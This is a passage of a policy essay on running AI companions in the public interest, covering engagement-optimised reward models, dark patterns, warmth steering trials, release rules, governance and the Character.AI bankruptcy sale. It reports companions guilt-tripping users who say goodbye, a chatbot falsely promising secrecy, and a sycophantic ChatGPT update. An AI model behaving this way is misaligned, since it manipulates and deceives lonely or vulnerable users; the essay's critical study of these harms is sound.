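Speed depends mainly on how fast the computer can read its memory, because it reads all 20 GB for each new token. A high-end gaming card that reads 1,000 GB a second could produce at most 50 tokens a second. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second could produce at most five, or about 225 words a minute, which is roughly as fast as people read and faster than they usually speak.

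Stored in the same way, the small Apertus model needs about 5 GB and will run on many ordinary laptops, while the large one needs 44 GB. Lita's model, Qwen3-Next-80B, needs 50 GB but uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it can reply quickly even on slower memory. The computer also has to stay on if the companion is to send messages during the day.

### Privacy without oversight

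The main objection to private companions is that nobody monitors them. If a man tells his home computer every night that he wants to die, no staff will get an alert, and no researcher will find out if the companion agrees with him. People can also download models whose safeguards others have removed, and a capable teenager can install one as easily as an adult.

Tidesson replies that adults do not need a platform to decide which conversations and attachments they may have, and that only actual harm justifies interference. People already keep diaries that nobody checks. A company that can read conversations may be doing so to sell advertising rather than to look after the person who wrote them.

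Researchers can also oversee the software without watching its users, by reading open-source code, as Feng and colleagues did, and by testing models with invented conversations. Users can choose to share what goes wrong. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, will give the Apertus researchers feedback that users of its assistant, Lumo, have volunteered, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Such feedback can reveal common faults, though people in the worst trouble may be the least likely to report them.

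These replies are convincing for an adult who chooses a private companion and understands how it works. They do not cover children, or friends whose messages end up in someone else's system. They are also weaker when a council gives a companion to an 85-year-old because she is isolated. The council is then the operator, even if the model runs in her living room and no one else sees her conversations. Before delivery, the council should test the exact model and persona she will use, check that the companion gives the right emergency numbers, and ask whether she wants it to alert a relative or neighbour if she seems to be in danger. Somebody should also keep phoning her, since the council will have no other way of knowing how she is.

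## Setting goals other than engagement and measuring them

A council can learn how one client is doing by phoning them, but an operator needs a measurable goal to find out whether a companion helps its users in general and whether the next version will help them more or less. Companies usually measure engagement because every message and return visit leaves a record.

### How a company optimises for engagement

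Chai Research runs Chai, an app that lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company has been unusually open about how it made these chatbots more engaging, and describes its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The models are now very old, but the method would work with any model that can write several replies to the same message.

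1. The company collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot, and labelled the replies by what the user did next. Under one scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking. Under another, it counted as good if the user did not press the button for a different reply.
2. A small language model learned to predict the label from the last part of the conversation. This is a reward model, a program that scores replies.
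3. When a user wrote something, the main chatbot composed four possible replies. The reward model scored them and the app sent the one with the highest score.
4. The company randomly gave some users this system and others the same chatbot without the reward model. It compared how long their conversations lasted and, in groups of at least 10,000 new users, how many were still using the app after 30 days.

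The choice of label made a large difference in a test of three reward models.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 new users would have stayed for a month anyway, 13 would have stayed with the combined model. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer.

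In the study by Irvine and colleagues, the model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back, so even a company that cares only about engagement has to decide whether it wants longer conversations or more return visits. The study did not measure whether anyone felt better. It reasonably assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating, but people may also keep talking because they are lonely or cannot sleep.

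Asking users for ratings did not help much either. Of the replies that Chai's users rated, 84% got the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. A public operator that relies on satisfaction scores will probably get high scores from nearly everyone for every version, which would make the versions hard to compare.

An operator could in principle use the same method with a better label, such as whether the user became less lonely. But Chai's users produced a label with almost every message, while a loneliness questionnaire produces one score per person every month or so. Those scores are enough to compare two versions of a companion but not to choose between four replies. For everyday adjustments the operator needs a faster measure, such as care staff's ratings of sample conversations, and it should check from time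 to time that the versions staff prefer also help users.

### What apps do to keep people

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companions reply when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and checked the replies for emotional manipulation. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that the companion would suffer. Others hinted at something the user would miss, and a few described physically holding the user back.

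PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of the goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average of these five. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. Flourish is a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as profit. It sold no extras at the time.

Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but one app isn't enough to tell whether the reason is its legal form, its business model or its developers' taste. The audit also doesn't prove that the other companies intended the manipulation. Users write many of the characters on these apps, and a language model trained on romantic fiction may produce clingy farewells without being instructed to. A public operator therefore has to test for such farewells even if it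 never intends to produce them.

The tactics delay people. In an experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Those who received a polite goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those told that the chatbot had one more thing to say sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Across the five tactics, curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

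The experiment shows that a longer conversation can be one the user was trying to end, although an extra minute and a half does little harm on its own. Complaints may not reveal the problem either. In a later experiment, people who read the "one more thing" reply were no more inclined to stop using the app or warn others about it than people who read a neutral reply.

Much of the pressure comes from the app around the chatbot. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. On each app, they followed a script to create an account, try everything that was free, subscribe, cancel, and come back after 4 and 25 hours away. They counted dark patterns, meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, and found 87 in how the apps presented information, 100 in how the apps presented choices,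 and 89 of other kinds.

Replika, Linky and Paradot all gave users virtual currency for opening the app each day, and all three assigned the relationship a level that rose with use. Linky put the daily reward on the subscription page. It also sent dozens of notifications a day, and to stop them users had to find at least four settings on two screens. When the researchers told the companions they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply".

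The counts are a poor basis for ranking the apps, because a small "X" button and a slot machine can each count once. They also cover only a new user's first days. But a buyer can use them as a list of features to prohibit, starting with daily rewards, relationship levels and notifications that are hard to turn off. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists prolonged conversations and weak ways of disengaging among the risks, but finds little evidence so far that such features cause harm across the population. A public operator can still leave these features out, since it gains nothing from them.

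### Liking a companion, wanting it and benefiting from it

An operator that avoids all these tactics must still decide how warm its companion should be. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B, from very cold to very warm. The researchers made them by adjusting a pattern in the model's internal calculations that made it seek a relationship. Strengthening the pattern made the model joke, profess feelings, claim to have had experiences and show more interest in the user, while weakening it made the model formal and distant. A written persona would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of its persona, and this method held up when users asked for a different manner.

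In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each version. They also randomized whether people talked about personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

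At the first session, people rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only four points. Over the same month, people became sadder about each week's conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. Those who had talked to a warm version were also about six points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

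None of this made a noticeable difference to wellbeing. The warm and cold groups had the same emotional health at the end, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. On loneliness and social connection, the warm group did 0.04 standard deviations better, which could easily be chance. The trial did not randomly assign anybody to go without AI, so it didn't test whether the companion itself helped.

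Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about people who, over time, liked their AI less but felt sadder about being without it. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern. The researchers estimate that warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of cold ones, and that a warm version that discussed personal matters produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with a cold version that discussed politics. The pattern is at most an early sign of dependence, because it includes people whose liking fell only slightly and whose sadness rose only slightly.

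Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth and weaker at very high warmth. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that peak, so an operator that gives an ordinary model a friendly persona could come close to maximizing attachment without meaning to. But among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

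People clearly noticed the model's memory, but it had almost no effect on how much they liked the model or on their wellbeing. A public operator may therefore need to store less about its users than developers assume, at least in the first month. But someone who has told a companion about her husband's death will still expect it to remember.

People who talked about personal matters also ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the first group missed a benefit more than it suffered harm. A companion that readily discusses the news could be better for people than one that keeps asking how they feel.

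There is some evidence that a companion designed around wellbeing can improve it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which university students with a wellness-oriented companion were better off emotionally at the end than students without it. An operator cannot assume that its own product has the same effect, so it has to measure its users' wellbeing.

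### Four goals to choose from

The most obvious goal is to reduce loneliness. Kirk and colleagues used an eight-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks, for example, how often people feel they lack companionship. Each answer scores from one to four, so totals run from 8 to 32. An operator should ask the questions before people start using the companion and again after one, three and six months. Asking after every chat would mostly measure the brief relief that earlier experiments found.

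The weaknesses of the ElliQ survey would make any companion look better than it is, so the evaluation needs a comparison group and follow-up calls to people who stop using the companion. The companion should never have access to the answers, since it could learn to coax people into giving better scores. Fraudsters could also use the answers to find lonely people, so the evaluator should store the answers separately from names and conversations.

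A second goal is for users to keep in contact with other people, since *Living with AI Companions* suggests that a companion may displace that contact. The Lubben scale measures it with six questions about how many relatives and friends someone hears from, can confide in and could call on for help. Scores change slowly, so twice a year is enough. For quicker results, an operator could text users each evening for one week every three months to ask whom they had spoken to that day.

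A companion could raise this number by nagging people into thirty-second phone calls. More contact is also not always better. For example, a woman who stops seeing a brother who bullies her will appear to be doing worse. The questions are already intrusive, and phone records, though more accurate than people's memories, would also expose friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

A third approach is to ask users what they want. At sign-up, each person could name one or two aims, such as joining a walking group or falling asleep without going over an argument. Mental health services have used a version of this, called goal attainment scaling, since the 1960s. The client and a worker agree beforehand what no progress, some progress and success would look like. The user then rates the result every month.

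Helping users achieve aims they set themselves is the goal that respects them most, but it is also the easiest to cheat on. Staff or the companion can steer people towards aims they would achieve anyway, or make the aims easier partway through. Someone outside the product team should help people set their aims, and the original wording should stay on file. Because the aims may be very private, users should be able to submit their rating without revealing the aim. Some people will only want someone to talk to, and operators should accept that as an aim.

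The fourth goal is ease of leaving, which an operator can test without collecting anything from users. It can repeat the farewell audit on every new version, with 200 scripted goodbyes and two people to judge the replies. It should also time cancelling, downloading the stored memories and deleting the account, and record what the companion sends after a week of silence. Even if none of the 200 replies is manipulative, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Developers may tune a companion to pass the standard goodbyes, so testers should vary the wording and say goodbye after long, emotional conversations as well as short ones.

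Leaving a companion can be difficult even if nobody obstructs it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) points out that these relationships have no natural end, and quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it. A public companion could offer a gentle ending, like that of some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, which grew up, found a partner and moved away. Making the companion die would be cruel, as children discovered with other Tamagotchis. The operator could also ask people why they left. Someone who leaves because she now has friends to talk to is a success, though Chai's figures would count her as a lost user.

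### A release rule, worked through

These measures matter only if a bad result can block a launch. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions, and it began withdrawing the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's manner, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because its other results were good, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. OpenAI has since said it will let behaviour problems block a launch (Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*).

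A public operator can avoid this by deciding in advance what would stop a release. Suppose a city's companion has 3,000 users, and the city wants to replace the language model with a newer one. It randomly gives the new version to half of the users who agree to a trial, while the other half keep the old one.

The primary measure is loneliness after 12 weeks, on the eight-question scale. A shorter trial would be risky because first impressions can change. In Kirk's trial, the difference in how engaging people found the warm and cold versions had shrunk by more than half by the twentieth session. If scores have a standard deviation of about five points, the city might decide not to accept an increase of half a point, or 0.1 standard deviations. That is small for one person, but it would affect everybody who uses the service.

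The number of people needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

where d is the harm threshold in standard deviations and r is the correlation between people's scores before and after. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of approving a version that is half a point worse at one in 40, and 0.84 gives a version that is truly no worse a four-in-five chance of passing. With d at 0.1 and r at 0.7, the answer is about 800. If 15% of people fail to answer the final questionnaire, the city must recruit about 940 for each group, or 1,880 altogether.

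With that many people, the margin of error is about 0.35 points either way, which leads to a simple decision.

| Loneliness with the new version, compared with the old | Decision |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.15 points higher, or lower | Release it, if it passes the other checks |
| 0.15 to 0.35 points higher | Keep the old version; revise the new one or run a fresh trial |
| More than 0.35 points higher | Reject it |

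In the top row, the trial has ruled out an increase of half a point. In the bottom row, it has shown that the new version is worse. The middle row covers inconclusive results, for which the city keeps its current version.

The other checks would be these:

- Before the trial starts, the new version must get through 200 scripted goodbyes without a manipulative reply.
- The city holds the release if people with the new version clearly have less contact with others.
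- It also holds the release if loneliness rises by more than half a point among the quarter of users with the fewest friends and relatives, because Stanford HAI reports worse results for such people. This group is small, so a harmless version would fail about one time in 12, which is a reasonable price for protecting them.
- If the companion encourages someone to harm themselves, the city suspends the new version that day and does not wait for the statistics.

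The results must include everyone who started, even those who stopped using the companion after a week. The city should publish the rule before the trial begins and have it applied by someone who did not work on the new version.

Twelve weeks is far too long to wait for a security fix, so the city can release minor repairs after the scripted tests alone and save the trial for changes to the model, persona, memory or unprompted messages. Several versions in a row could also each be slightly worse than the last and still pass. The city should therefore keep the first approved version, which is possible with an open-weight model, and occasionally test new versions against it.

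Third, many services are too small for a trial with a half-point threshold. A one-point threshold would need only about 200 people per group at the end, but it could allow a harm that matters across a large service. Small operators that use the same companion would do better to run one trial together. An operator that cannot do either should change its companion rarely and say that it doesn't know whether the changes help.

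This rule only compares one version with another. A new version could be no worse than the old one and still make people lonelier, so before the first launch the city still needs a comparison with people who have no AI companion.

### The charge of paternalism

Some people will object that a public body should not decide what is good for its users. Adults may prefer a long evening with a chatbot to a walking group, and nobody measures whether their television makes them more sociable. Linthicum reports that experts at the Stanford workshop could not agree on when protecting adults becomes paternalism, although many thought companions should be practice for human relationships rather than a replacement.

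One reply is that people's current behavior doesn't always reflect what they want. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but is trying to quit, which satisfies the craving but defeats the larger aim. Chai trained its reward model on what users did next, without asking what they hoped for, so the model could learn only from immediate wants. Asking users about their aims gives those aims some weight.

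People may also keep using a chatbot because they have nothing better. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, following some of them over six months. Many had doubts about this use but continued because other support seemed out of reach. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." This person already wants more contact with people, so that goal is hardly just an official's idea of what is good for them.

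These replies do not cover somebody who has thought about it and wants only the chatbot. That person is not like a smoker who wants to quit, and an official who assumes otherwise is being paternalistic. So it matters how the operator uses its goals. The release rule determines which version the city offers, based on averages. It does not cut anybody off after an hour or make the companion ask every night whether they have rung their sister. Reminders of that kind should be off unless users switch them on, and the operator should tell users at the start what it is trying to achieve.

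Choosing the companion that works best on average can still be unfair to a minority. A housebound man with no family, for example, might do better with a warmer one. The operator could let him choose it, but should tell him what the research has found, because warmth also affects how people see the AI. In Kirk's trial, it moved their view 14 points along a 100-point scale from tool to friend.

The objection is strongest when the goal is contact with other people, because some adults are content with very little. A public operator should treat a fall in contact as a warning about that version of the companion, not as a failing in the user. The objection is much weaker against measuring loneliness, which is by definition unwelcome, and has almost no force against making the companion easy to leave.

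## Who controls the service, its data and its closure

A city that publishes a release rule can still drop it when a new mayor wants a cheaper product. Whether the rule lasts depends on who runs the companion, who can overrule them and what the law lets them do with users' conversations. The same people will decide what happens to users if the service closes.

### Five legal forms

National laws differ, so the table gives the usual arrangement for each form.

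| Form | Who appoints the board | Who can dismiss it | Can it sell the assets? | How users are heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Politicians appoint the head; there is often no board | The same politicians | Yes, and a reorganisation can move them without a sale | Elections and complaints |
| Independent public corporation | The government, within limits set by a charter or statute | The government, often only for stated reasons | Only as the charter or statute allows | Consultations and complaints |
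| Charity | The existing trustees, or the members | The trustees or members; a regulator or court in serious cases | Yes, but the money must serve the charity's purpose | However the trustees choose |
| User cooperative | The members, with one vote each | The members | Yes, if enough members agree | Votes and meetings |
| Company with a binding public purpose | The shareholders | The shareholders | Usually | As customers |

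A government agency is the quickest choice because it already exists. New York's Office for the Aging, for example, provides ElliQ. Voters can replace the politicians in charge, but few people choose a governor based on a companion service. Those politicians can also order changes to what a companion tells its users, for instance about the closure of a local hospital.

An independent public corporation gives staff some independence from ministers. At the BBC, the government chooses five of the fourteen board members, including the chair, and the board chooses the rest. Under a similar arrangement, a minister would struggle to dictate what an AI companion says. But formal independence does not guarantee funding. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which helped to pay for PBS and local stations. Within weeks,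 the corporation announced that it would close.

A charity's trustees must use everything it owns for its stated purpose. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission can remove trustees for serious misconduct or mismanagement. These rules protect the charity's money better than they protect its users. If the charity's purpose is to relieve loneliness, trustees could sell the chatbot to a company and spend the proceeds on a befriending scheme while still serving that purpose.

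In a cooperative, users own the service and can vote out the board. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, works this way for health data. People store copies of their records with it, decide which research projects may use them, and can become members with a vote. The Inference Cooperative also gives its members a say in how it runs. This model suits people who like meetings, but housebound older users are unlikely to stand for election. The most active members of a companion cooperative might also be its heaviest users, who could vote for the warm, clinging persona that a public operator ought to avoid.

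Flourish, the wellness app that never tried to stop users from leaving when they said goodbye, belongs to a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, where many US companies register, the directors of such a company must balance profit against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Only shareholders, not users, can sue directors who fail to do this, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. Britain's community interest companies have a regulator and an "asset lock", which stops them from transferring assets to private owners for less than market value but still lets them sell at full price.

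For a council or a small national scheme, a charity is probably the best of the five, provided its governing document adds some protection for users. It should bar the trustees from selling users' conversations separately from the service, and from transferring the service to anyone who does not accept the same restrictions. A second charity, perhaps one for older people, should have a veto over any change to those clauses. Otherwise, trustees who are short of money could remove them.

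Users also need seats on the board. The charity could fill two or three by drawing lots among all users, since elections would favour confident people with time to campaign. It could then offer those chosen transport, a telephone link and someone to go through the papers with them. A former user should also have a seat, because people who have left know things that satisfied users do not.

### The duty of loyalty

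The law can also require the operator, whatever its form, to act in its users' interest. Doctors and lawyers already owe their clients this duty of loyalty, because clients have to reveal things that could hurt them and cannot easily judge the advice they get. Someone with such a duty is called a fiduciary. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some digital companies are in a similar position, because they know a great deal about their users, who know little about them, and they invite users to trust them.

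Balkin's information fiduciaries would have three duties: to look after people's data (care), not to disclose it in ways that betray users' trust (confidentiality), and not to use it against the people it came from (loyalty). Balkin had search engines and social networks in mind, but a companion fits the description better. People are more likely to tell a companion than a search engine that they are afraid of their husband, and a companion may also ask personal questions, such as how they slept.

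Suppose a man tells a council's companion AI that the council has wrongly cut his home care. A loyal companion would help him write a complaint, even though soothing him or changing the subject would save the council money. Loyalty would also mean that the operator could not use his fear of being alone to keep him talking, or let a funder search his conversations for reasons to cut his care further.

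Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School made the main case against giving online companies a legal duty of loyalty to their users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argue that if the company earns its money by holding people's attention and targeting advertisements at them, its directors cannot also be loyal to users. By contrast, a doctor may profit from an extra appointment, but the profession does not depend on making patients worse off. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague new duty would make dominant companies look respectable and draw effort away from breaking them up or banning their worst practices.

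Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money. They cannot dump waste in a river just because it is profitable, and a legal duty to users would likewise take priority over shareholders' interests. Some kinds of targeted advertising would become illegal, which is partly the aim. Balkin also wants stronger competition law and sees no reason to choose between that and a duty to users.

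Balkin is right about the order of legal duties, but Khan and Pozen's objection remains strong in practice. A company with a financial reason to bend a vague rule will try to, and judges would have to decide case by case whether a clingy farewell is disloyal. A public-interest companion avoids much of this conflict because nobody earns more when users stay longer. But it can have a different conflict, because a council owes duties to taxpayers as well as to the man whose care it has cut, and its managers answer to politicians who want to spend less.

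The operator's founding document therefore needs to put users first where interests conflict. It also needs to include specific examples, such as "Never use a conversation to assess the user's entitlement to a service", because "Act in the user's interest" leaves a manager too much room. Users should be able to enforce the duty in court, and so should a regulator acting for them, because an isolated person with a grievance is unlikely to sue alone.

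### When the state hears confidences

A company that reads people's conversations may try to sell them something, but a government can stop their benefits, take their children into care, deport them or imprison them. A woman might tell her companion that her son has moved back in, which could affect a discount she gets for living alone. If people think the council is listening for such remarks, those with the most to lose will avoid the service or say nothing important.

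Governments have broken promises about how they would use personal data. When Singapore introduced TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing system, ministers told the public that the data would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021 the government disclosed that the police could demand the data under general criminal law and had already used it in a murder investigation. Parliament then restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime. The ministers may have been sincere at first, but existing law did not support their promise.

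The cheapest protection is to keep the operator separate from the authority that funds it. The council would fund a charity to run the service and would receive only summary figures, such as the number of users and their average loneliness scores, with any group of fewer than ten people left out. Council staff would then be unable to follow up on what users say, as South Korean care workers can with CareCall because they see what was said. The charity could restore part of this benefit by letting users send a particular message to their caseworker.

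The next protection is a law that bars the police and benefits, tax and immigration officials from using the conversations. One model is the US rule that prosecutors generally cannot use a patient's drug treatment records against them without consent or a special court order. Under such a law, officials will sometimes miss a fraud or a crime that they could have discovered. The law should make an exception for immediate danger to life, under which staff pass on the person's address and the nature of the danger, but not months of conversation. Where possible, they should call a mental health crisis team instead of the police.

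Legal protections for personal data can be removed. The US Census Bureau must keep people's answers confidential, but Congress lifted that protection during the Second World War, and the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. If an operator never stores conversations, it will have none to hand over if the law changes.

Keeping conversations and memories on the user's own device makes it harder for the police to seize many people's records at once, because they would have to seize the devices one person at a time. If the companion's model runs on a server, the device can send only what is needed for each reply, and the server can delete it straight afterwards. The drawbacks fall mostly on users. Someone whose device breaks loses years of shared memories unless she has an encrypted backup, and the backup is useless if she forgets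 the password. A controlling relative in the same house may be a greater danger to her than any official, and can easily pick up the device. Staff also cannot review a bad reply unless she sends it to them.

Finally, an independent auditor can check that the operator follows these rules. The auditor should examine the log of who opened which record and why, try to recover data that the operator says it has deleted, and publish how many requests public authorities made and how many the operator granted. An audit costs money every year and usually finds a breach only after it has happened. The auditor could also become another stranger who reads the conversations, and so should work from access logs and test accounts.

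A council should begin with the separate operator and the audit, which it can arrange without new legislation. A national service should not open until the legal bar is in force, because it would hold far more confidences and be owned by a government. Anyone who wants to store their data on their own device should be able to, but making this compulsory would be hard on people who lose their devices.

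### What users' accounts suggest about fair rules

People who already use AI companions describe harms that a privacy policy alone would not prevent. A consent form gives people little real choice when they see no other support within reach, as was the case for many people in Vecchione and colleagues' study. All users' data should therefore be protected from the police and from resale automatically, without users having to find the right setting.

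Control also matters to some users, including the women in Feng and colleagues' study who built or modified their own companions. A public operator can give users some of this control without requiring them to write code, by letting them read, correct and delete the information the companion stores about them.

Users also talk about other people, who may know as little about what happens to their words and pictures as Borges's friends did. Users cannot consent on their behalf, so a companion should store as little as it can about a user's friends and relatives. These studies involved only about 40 people in total, so an operator should consult its own clients on its draft rules before adopting them, and ask in particular whom they would not want to hear their conversations.

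Some users also fear losing their companion, and most companies give them no say in how that happens.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license nearly everything it owned. This included the conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to people registered as minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The service had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so at least nine million of the US accounts went unused in a typical month. Many of their owners had probably forgotten them and would not have seen the sale notice on the company's blog.

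Each conversation came with the user's profile and IP address, plus a risk score if the company had flagged the user. People had discussed suicide, eating disorders and sex, often with characters who claimed to be therapists or doctors. One of these characters told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

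Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal data can sell the data only in a way that fits the policy, or with a court's approval after an independent consumer privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise. Character.AI told users in its policy that it did not sell their personal information for money, but it argued that the policy already allowed it to transfer data as part of a sale, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman, Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The Trustee also pointed out that the chatbot told users who asked that it would share nothing without their permission.

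Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had entered the case two days after the bankruptcy filing. They demanded that any buyer honour users' opt-outs (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in 2025 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The states warned that a new owner could reverse this voluntary decision (WisBusiness, *Dept. of Justice*, 2026).

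At first they made little progress. On 30 October the judge, Brendan Shannon, encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not order one, and indicated that he would overrule objections to the auction rules. The company then published a 48-page standard contract for buyers. It included none of the nine conditions the states had set for anyone who acquired the platform and its data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). It did specify that investigations by attorneys general would not count as serious enough to affect the deal.

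In mid-November the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman after all. According to Nguyen (2026) in *Keeping Kids Safe*, the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, to advise the court on how any sale would affect users' privacy. The appointment came about two weeks before the auction, which left her little time to examine the records of 21 million accounts.

The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was registered on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI accepted its offer of $10 million in cash as the opening bid. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backers secret, but the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that they be named. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

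By 20 November, when it objected to the proposed terms, the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. Under those terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete data when users asked, and could pass conversations to another company without telling users. The coalition asked the court to reject the terms, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale, and attach conditions to protect other users.

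They also wanted to exclude the AI models that Character.AI had trained on such data. Jones explains that deleting the chats may not be enough, because a model can retain personal details from its training and people can sometimes extract them. Even if nobody does, the buyer still profits from conversations that the company may have had no right to use. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy models built on data from children under 13. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied, so somebody could check which models were affected.

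The auction took place in early December. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It would get the brand, the app, the models and the adult users' accounts and conversations. Disney won a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the technology for $20 million, without the app or the chat histories.

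The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, promised that no under-18 user's account or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs. That meets one of the states' main demands, but its effect depends on how the company identifies minors. A 14-year-old who registered as 20 would count as an adult. A 19-year-old who confided in a chatbot at 16 may also count as one, and the company has not explained whether those conversations would transfer. The promise also does not remove what the models learned from children's chats.

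The company objects to calling the deal a sale of data. It argues that the conversations move with the platform so that users can carry on where they left off. This is reasonable, and many users would be more upset to lose their characters than to see them change owner. But the argument justifies transferring only the accounts of people who want to continue. The owners of millions of unused accounts gain nothing from the transfer, and it would have been fairer to ask them first.

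As of 5 December 2026, the court had not decided whether to approve the sale. Judge Shannon was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, later than originally scheduled in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and the company hoped to complete the sale around the end of the month. If it falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform.

The cash part of the bid comes to about $1.20 for each US account, which raises the question of whether users could have bought the service themselves. But a cooperative would also have taken over a business losing at least $8 million a month, so its members would have had to raise the equivalent of the purchase price about every three months to cover the losses.

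### 23andMe's sale to a non-profit

The genetic testing company 23andMe went through a similar process in 2025, but the winning bidder was a non-profit. 23andMe held the genetic data of about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March, and by June roughly 1.9 million of them had asked it to delete their data. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. The court then allowed another round, which TTAM Research Institute won with $305 million. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up the non-profit to make the purchase.

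More than two dozen states sued to stop 23andMe from selling the data without each customer's explicit consent. The court had appointed an ombudsman, Neil Richards, a law professor who has long argued for a duty of loyalty in privacy law. TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data and withdraw from research at any time. It also agreed to set up a privacy advisory board and to restrict who could receive the data if it sold the business or went bankrupt. A judge approved the sale in June 2025.

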